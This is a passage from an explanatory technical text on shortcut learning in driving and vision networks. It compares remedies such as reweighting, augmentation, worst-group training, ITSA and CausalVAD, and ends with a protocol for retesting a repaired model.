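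Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, measured the effect of language more directly by running SimLingo repeatedly on the Bench2Drive routes, with and without its written output. Language clearly improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small network to turn the written output on or off based on SimLingo's internal activity. The success rate was about 67% with language always on, 70% with it always off, and 76% when the small network controlled it.

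Switching language on at random gave at most 71%, so the timing matters, and language seems to help in some situations. But this doesn't show that it helps by directing the model to the right evidence. The small network learned from which mode succeeded, and choosing well between two imperfect planners can improve results regardless of why they differ.

A third approach rewards a model for reasoning that is consistent with both the image and the planned path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a planner this way. They tested it on 66 real street scenes to which an image generator had added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. The planned path was an appropriate response to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, compared with 24.2% for a version trained only for accurate paths and 15.4% for Alpamayo 1.5.

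The model's reasoning and path both responded appropriately, and for the same reason, in only 7.6% of scenes, compared with about 4.5% for the other two models, a difference of two scenes out of 66. The test was open-loop, and the same family of AI models that painted the hazards also judged the responses. The result is encouraging for hazard response but too small to establish that more faithful reasoning caused the improvement.

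To separate the effect of reasoning from that of the image, an experimenter could combine the matched pairs with edited text and keep the motion history the same throughout:

| | Text mentions the hazard | Text states that the road is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard in the image | The car should brake | Braking shows that the image can override the text |
| Empty road | Braking shows that the text alone can control the path | The car should drive on |

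Nguyen and colleagues tested both conditions in which the text and image disagree, but only on a few CARLA routes. Testing all four conditions in closed loop on a planner like Foutter and colleagues' would show whether training for faithful reasoning makes the planner respond more to the hazard itself or only to its own description of the hazard.

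## Removing a shortcut and checking that it is gone

Once a test exposes a shortcut, engineers can try to remove it by changing the training data, the network's inputs, the training objective or the architecture. Two repairs have already come up: giving depth networks their camera's calibration, and correcting Alpamayo 1.5's path while the model generates it. Retraining on a disjoint split only stops memorised streets from raising the benchmark score, so it is not a repair.

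A repair can raise a benchmark score and still leave the shortcut in place. It can also weaken one shortcut but increase the failures caused by another.

### Changing the training data

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation. In the invented table of 1,000 image patches, 960 follow the rule "dark edge means obstacle" and 40 break it. If each of the 40 exceptions counts 24 times as much as each other patch during training, all four cells of the table carry equal weight and Cramér's V falls to zero. This requires no new images, but the network may memorise the 40 exceptions. Collecting more images of obstacles without shadows takes longer but reduces that risk.

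A planner that copies its last action goes wrong when the driver would change what they are doing. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian et al., 2022) compared several remedies for this shortcut on CARLA routes with dense traffic. An ordinary imitation network given the last seven frames completed 34.1% of the routes. Giving more weight to moments when the action changed raised this to 41.9%.

They also tried DAGGER, in which the network drives and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the network gets into. This adds situations to the training data that recordings of competent drivers lack. With 150,000 steps collected this way, the network completed 42.7% of the routes. The standard deviation across three training runs was about 6 to 8 percentage points for each of these methods, so small differences between them mean little.

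Augmentation alters copies of the training images so that the cue no longer goes with the answer. Stojnić and colleagues used it against the traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. Adding blur to the usual training made a network less sensitive to traces of compression and resizing, but hardly affected its sensitivity to traces of the camera's make and aperture. Combining blur, greyscale and colour jitter (random changes in colour and brightness) greatly reduced its sensitivity to both kinds of trace. Augmentation also raised accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes from 26.4% to 30.0%.

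Altering colour or blurring images to remove a shortcut can also remove information that a driving network needs. The network needs colour to tell a red light from a green one, and blur can erase a distant pedestrian, so an engineer should check afterwards that the network can still tell the lights apart and detect distant pedestrians.

Edits aimed at one cue can lower accuracy if they also change the object being classified. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, pasted photographs of birds onto land or water scenes and added a watermark, both of which usually matched the kind of bird. Varying the backgrounds in training raised worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of cues the network handles worst, from 66.5% to 93.4%. But when 5% of the training edits swapped the bird for one of the other kind and kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%.

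An edit can also leave the shortcut untouched. When Alavi made the edits with an image generator, only 14% to 43% of those that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background. Someone using generated images should therefore inspect a sample by hand for both faults.

### Restricting the inputs

Removing an input prevents a network from using it, but the input may also carry information the network needs. VAD, for example, planned much less accurately without ego status. In the CARLA experiment by Wen and colleagues, a network that received only the latest frame could no longer copy its past action, but it also couldn't estimate its own speed. It completed 13.1% of the routes and most often failed by accelerating along straight roads until it crashed.

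A milder method hides the input in some training examples, chosen at random. Hiding past frames this way gave a success rate of 35.6%, barely different from ordinary training.

Another approach, masking, limits which parts of the image a model relies on. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues applied it to robot models that relied on irrelevant parts of the scene (*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, 2026). They trained a small network on human annotations to mark the regions that matter for a task, such as the robot's gripper and the object to pick up. While fine-tuning the robot model, they penalized it more the further its attention (the weights that set how much each image region contributes) departed from the marked regions. After training, the robot model receives the whole image and no longer needs the masks.

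Across eight simulated tasks, the average success rate of the model π0.5 rose from 83% to 88% in familiar scenes and from 41% to 71% when unrelated objects were scattered on the table as distractors. On a real robot arm with unused furniture parts nearby, success at assembling a drawer rose from 30% to 67%, with 30 attempts per condition. The overlap between the model's attention and human-drawn masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93, but training rewarded this overlap, so the success rates with distractors are better evidence.

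Choosing the relevant regions is harder on a road than on a table, because a hazard can appear almost anywhere. A mask around a car would probably also include the shadow beneath it, so this method would not remove that shortcut.

### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which depends little on rare exceptions. Worst-group training minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

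minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ).

Here θ is the network's weights and L_g is its average loss on group g. The shadow example has four groups: obstacles and road patches, each with and without a dark edge. Suppose a network that relies on the edge has a loss of 0.1 on the 960 ordinary patches and 3 on the 40 exceptions, while a network that relies on shape has a loss of 0.3 on every patch. Ordinary training favours the edge network because its average loss is 0.216, lower than the shape network's 0.3. Worst-group training favours the shape network, since the edge network's loss on its worst group is 3.

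Alavi compared ordinary training with worst-group training on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car. Worst-group training raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 80.5%.

Worst-group training requires a group label for every training image. A recording team may log night and rain, but somebody would have to label the shadow under every car. Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. In another of Alavi's experiments, 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs contained four artificial cues, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. The expected number of pictures in which all four cues were misleading is 8,000 × 0.05⁴ = 0.05, so the training set probably contained none. Worst-group training reached 34.4%, compared with 70.9% when Alavi randomised all four cues in the training pictures.

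Invariant risk minimisation uses environments, such as cities or fleets, in place of groups. It trains the model to learn internal features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. If a cue predicts the answer well in Boston but badly in Singapore, the best classifier using that cue differs between the two cities, so the objective penalises relying on it.

Invariant risk minimisation has a mixed record. On NICO, a set of animal pictures whose test images include unfamiliar backgrounds, Wen and colleagues list 41.5% accuracy for the method and 42.6% for ordinary training. A variant that infers the environments itself reached 46.6%, so the choice of environments may matter a great deal. In driving, the penalty would also fail to discourage reliance on a cue that never varies, such as KITTI's camera height, because a cue that is the same in every recording would count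 as invariant.

Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (2022), in *ITSA*, avoid the need to name groups, environments or shortcuts. They worked on stereo networks, which estimate depth by matching two images taken side by side. Networks trained on computer-generated pairs can rely on artefacts, such as local colours that agree unusually well between the two images. ITSA changes each training image slightly, in the direction that affects the network's internal features most, and penalises the resulting change in those features:

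loss = depth error + (λ / 2) × (‖z_left − z*_left‖ + ‖z_right − z*_right‖).

Here z stands for the features of an original image, z* for those of the altered one, and λ for the strength of the penalty.

ITSA includes a small test in which networks were trained on handwritten digits with black backgrounds and tested on digits with coloured backgrounds. Its penalty raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 40.9% to 56.9%. An older penalty, which limits how much information the features contain, gave the best accuracy on the original digits (99.0%) and the worst on the coloured ones (21.8%). Stereo networks trained with ITSA on synthetic images also worked on real images. At night and in bad weather, they did better than networks fine-tuned on real images.

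ITSA relies on shortcuts being sensitive to small changes in the pixels. This is plausible for colour artefacts, but a thick shadow or a familiar street would still be recognisable after such changes, so ITSA's penalty probably wouldn't remove those shortcuts.

Adversarial removal targets a known cue in an already trained network. Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer after the network's features and trained it in alternation with a classifier. The classifier learns to predict an image's compression setting from the layer's output. The layer learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible while keeping its output close to the original features. This made a range of widely used models less sensitive to compression and left recognition as good as before or slightly better. The same idea did not help against copied actions. In CARLA, adversarially removing information about the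 previous action gave a success rate of 31.2%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

### Priming with the right evidence

Wen and colleagues had more success by making the right evidence easier for the network to use. A first module estimates the action from the latest frame alone, which doesn't reveal the previous action. The main network receives this rough estimate together with all seven frames. It tends to learn to build on the estimate, which is simple to use and already close to the answer.

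With priming, the network completed 49.3% of the routes and ran out of time on 12 of 100, down from 36. The drop in timeouts is the best evidence that it copies less, because a stopped car that copies its last action stays stopped. The same architecture with all seven frames going to both modules completed 37.1%, so the gain doesn't come from the extra module.

Priming requires someone to know which part of the input is trustworthy. When the shortcut is copying past actions, that part is clearly the latest frame. Choosing a frame doesn't help when the shortcut is relying on shadows in KITTI recordings, because every frame contains them.

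### Separating perception from ego status

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture instead. Its version of VAD, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One detects objects, maps the road and plans without ego status, and the other plans with it. A final module combines the two results.

On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had an L2 error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for VAD. Adding only the split, without the other additions, raised the L2 error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres but lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15%.

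One of those additions trains the first branch to imitate internal features of the second, which receives the speed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that speed information could leak into the first branch this way, but argue that the amount is negligible. Training a probe to predict speed from the first branch's features, with and without the imitation, would measure the leak.

### CausalVAD

In *CausalVAD* (March 2026), Tang, Zhou and colleagues try to remove the influence of driving contexts from VAD. They start from the idea of a confounder, something that affects both the evidence and the answer. For example, vehicles ahead brake mostly at junctions, and drivers also slow down at junctions for other reasons. Recordings therefore exaggerate how much a driver responds to the vehicle ahead.

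The backdoor adjustment corrects for this by looking at each context separately, then averaging over the contexts in their overall proportions:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

In this example, S is whether the vehicle ahead brakes, Y is whether the driver brakes, and Z is the context. The term do(S = s) means setting S to the value s, as in an experiment, rather than observing it.

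Suppose that 30% of all driving happens at junctions, but 90% of the moments when the vehicle ahead brakes happen there. When the vehicle ahead brakes, the driver also brakes 90% of the time at junctions and 60% of the time elsewhere. In the recordings, the driver therefore brakes in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87% of these moments. The adjustment instead weights the two rates by the shares of all driving, 30% and 70%, which gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 69%.

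The formula gives the right answer only if Z covers the confounders that matter. CausalVAD doesn't have a list of them, so it groups the internal features of a trained VAD into typical contexts: 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the movement of other road users. It then estimates the part of each feature that these contexts predict and subtracts it. Tang and colleagues describe this as an approximation of the adjustment. The groups aren't guaranteed to be confounders and may instead be useful information about the road, although a learned gate can limit how much the network subtracts.

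Compared with VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD it builds on, CausalVAD reduced the L2 error on nuScenes from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and the collision rate from 0.44% to 0.11%. The L2 error fell by 36% on turns and 27% on straight stretches, as one would expect if the planner relied less on a bias toward driving straight. CausalVAD also raised the NAVSIM score from 80.5 to 87.2 and the success rate on Bench2Drive from 14.2% to 19.4%.

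These results show that CausalVAD is a better planner, but the gains could come from better detection rather than from removing a shortcut. Both projects therefore also tested the finished planners with altered speed inputs. The table shows the results with the speed input set to zero.

| Planner | L2 error, true speed (m) | L2 error, speed zero (m) | Increase (m) | Bench2Drive points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
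| VAD | 0.61 | 5.54 | 4.93 | 29.7 |
| AdaptiveAD | 0.47 | 4.08 | 3.61 | 29.6 |
| VAD-tiny | 0.74 | 6.94 | 6.20 | 30.6 |
| CausalVAD | 0.54 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 31.8 |

In open loop, both new planners depend less on the speed input than their baselines do, and their error rises about 30% less. But it still reaches roughly nine times its normal level, and in closed loop the new planners lose as many points as their baselines. *CausalVAD* describes VAD-tiny as having no ego-status inputs, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The speed may enter through the bird's-eye view, as it does in VAD.

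Like the earlier speed test on VAD, this one is weak evidence about shortcuts in any case. In a second test, Tang and colleagues added noise to the internal features for the map and for other road users. With the strongest noise on the map features, VAD-tiny's L2 error rose to 2.35 metres and CausalVAD's to 0.86 metres. They interpret CausalVAD's stability as evidence that they had cut false links, but a planner that ignored the map would be even more stable.

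A test of the junction shortcut would give both models two scenes, one with a vehicle braking on an open road and one with an empty junction. Each scene would have a matched control, and all the scenes would have the same motion history. If VAD-tiny brakes for the empty junction but not for the vehicle, and CausalVAD brakes for the vehicle but not for the empty junction, the repair has removed that shortcut.

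### When one repair exposes another shortcut

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2022) found that suppressing one shortcut can amplify others. It introduced UrbanCars, which makes this effect measurable by scoring images with a misleading background separately from those with a misleading nearby object. Alavi later applied a method that trains a network once and then gives extra weight to the images it got wrong. The method closed the gap for backgrounds, but accuracy on images with a misleading object ended up 16.4 points below normal.

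Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which the network adds up its evidence. Suppose a detector gives an object's shape 2 points, a shadow beneath it 3 points and typical surroundings 4 points. A misleading cue subtracts its points from the total, and the detector is correct when the total is above zero.

| Image | Before the repair | After removing the shadow cue |
|---|---|---|
| Only the surroundings mislead | 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, correct | 2 − 4 = −2, wrong |
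| Only the shadow misleads | 2 − 3 + 4 = 3, correct | 2 + 4 = 6, correct |
| Both mislead | 2 − 3 − 4 = −5, wrong | 2 − 4 = −2, wrong |

The surroundings count for 4 points throughout. The detector fails on the first image only because the shadow no longer compensates for them. The worst case has improved from −5 to −2, but the detector now fails on one kind of image that it used to get right.

In the bird photographs, varying one cue in training also lowered accuracy on pictures where the other cue was misleading. Varying the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and varying the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Varying both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Li proposes another way to treat several shortcuts together, using an ensemble of final layers.

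Stojnić and colleagues trained an adversarial layer using only compression settings, yet it also reduced sensitivity to other traces, such as those of resizing and camera type. They note that this contradicts the earlier finding.

The two results may be compatible. Compression, resizing and camera hardware all leave faint pixel patterns, so a network probably detects them with many of the same features, and weakening those features affects its detection of all three. A background and a watermark have less in common. Alavi removed four of eight artificial cues and found no benefit for the other four. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only those four were misleading. The two studies also used different measures. Stojnić and colleagues measured sensitivity to each trace, while Alavi measured accuracy when a remaining cue was misleading.

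On this view, a repair aimed at one fleet's compression might also reduce the model's reliance on that fleet's sharpening. But one aimed at shadows probably wouldn't reduce its reliance on vertical position, and could make that reliance more harmful.

### A protocol for the second test

The comparison is only fair if the engineer prepares it before the repair:

1. Set aside the matched pairs from the original test and keep them out of the repair. Decide how large a remaining effect would be acceptable.
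2. Train a control network with the same amount of extra training and the same kind of edit, but without changing the suspected cue. Train each version several times if possible.
3. Run the original matched-pair test on the old, control and repaired networks. Use a control edit of the same kind as the real one. When Alavi compared background swaps with minor edits such as crops and flips, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits. With harmless swaps as the comparison, it flagged none.
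4. Record how far the network's score moves as well as how often its answer changes. With Alavi's eight cues, changing one rarely altered the answer because the others outvoted it. A test based on changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while one based on scores found all eight cues.
5. Test the other known cues, both alone and together with the repaired one.
6. Report in-distribution accuracy, out-of-distribution accuracy and the size of each cue's effect, before and after the repair. Give the results for every group as well as the average.
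7. For a planner, repeat the test in closed loop and include the matching empty roads.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an obstacle detector relies on shadows. An engineer retrains it on images with many shadows painted out, and trains a control on images with equally large patches of bare road repainted. The test uses 1,000 photographs of obstacles, with the original detector, the retrained one and the control all set to the same rate of false alarms. The out-of-distribution test uses real obstacles photographed under overcast skies.

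| Measure | Original | Control | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution: obstacles found (%) | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Out-of-distribution: obstacles found (%) | 72 | 73 | 85 |
| Effect of removing the shadow (points) | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| Effect of changing the surroundings (points) | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Effect of changing both (points) | 33 | 32 | 15 |

Each effect is the share of obstacles found after a harmless edit minus the share found after the real edit. The shadow effect fell by 15 points. Painting out the shadows accounts for 14 of them, since the control shows that extra training alone barely matters. The detector also finds many more real obstacles with faint shadows, but it scores one point lower on the ordinary test.

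Suppose that, across 1,000 photographs, the repaired network misses 45 obstacles only when the shadow is absent and 15 only after the harmless edit. McNemar's test gives (45 − 15)² / 60 = 15, well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 1.5 to 4.5 points. The shortcut is weaker but not gone. With only 100 photographs, the counts might have been 5 and 2, giving a test statistic of 1.3, and the engineer could have wrongly concluded that the repair had removed the shortcut.

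The effect of the surroundings has more than doubled, because the detector no longer uses the shadow to compensate for an unusual background. The repaired detector is still better than the original when both cues are missing, so there is no reason to go back. The next step is to vary the surroundings in training as well, then repeat the test in every row and add a test of vertical position.
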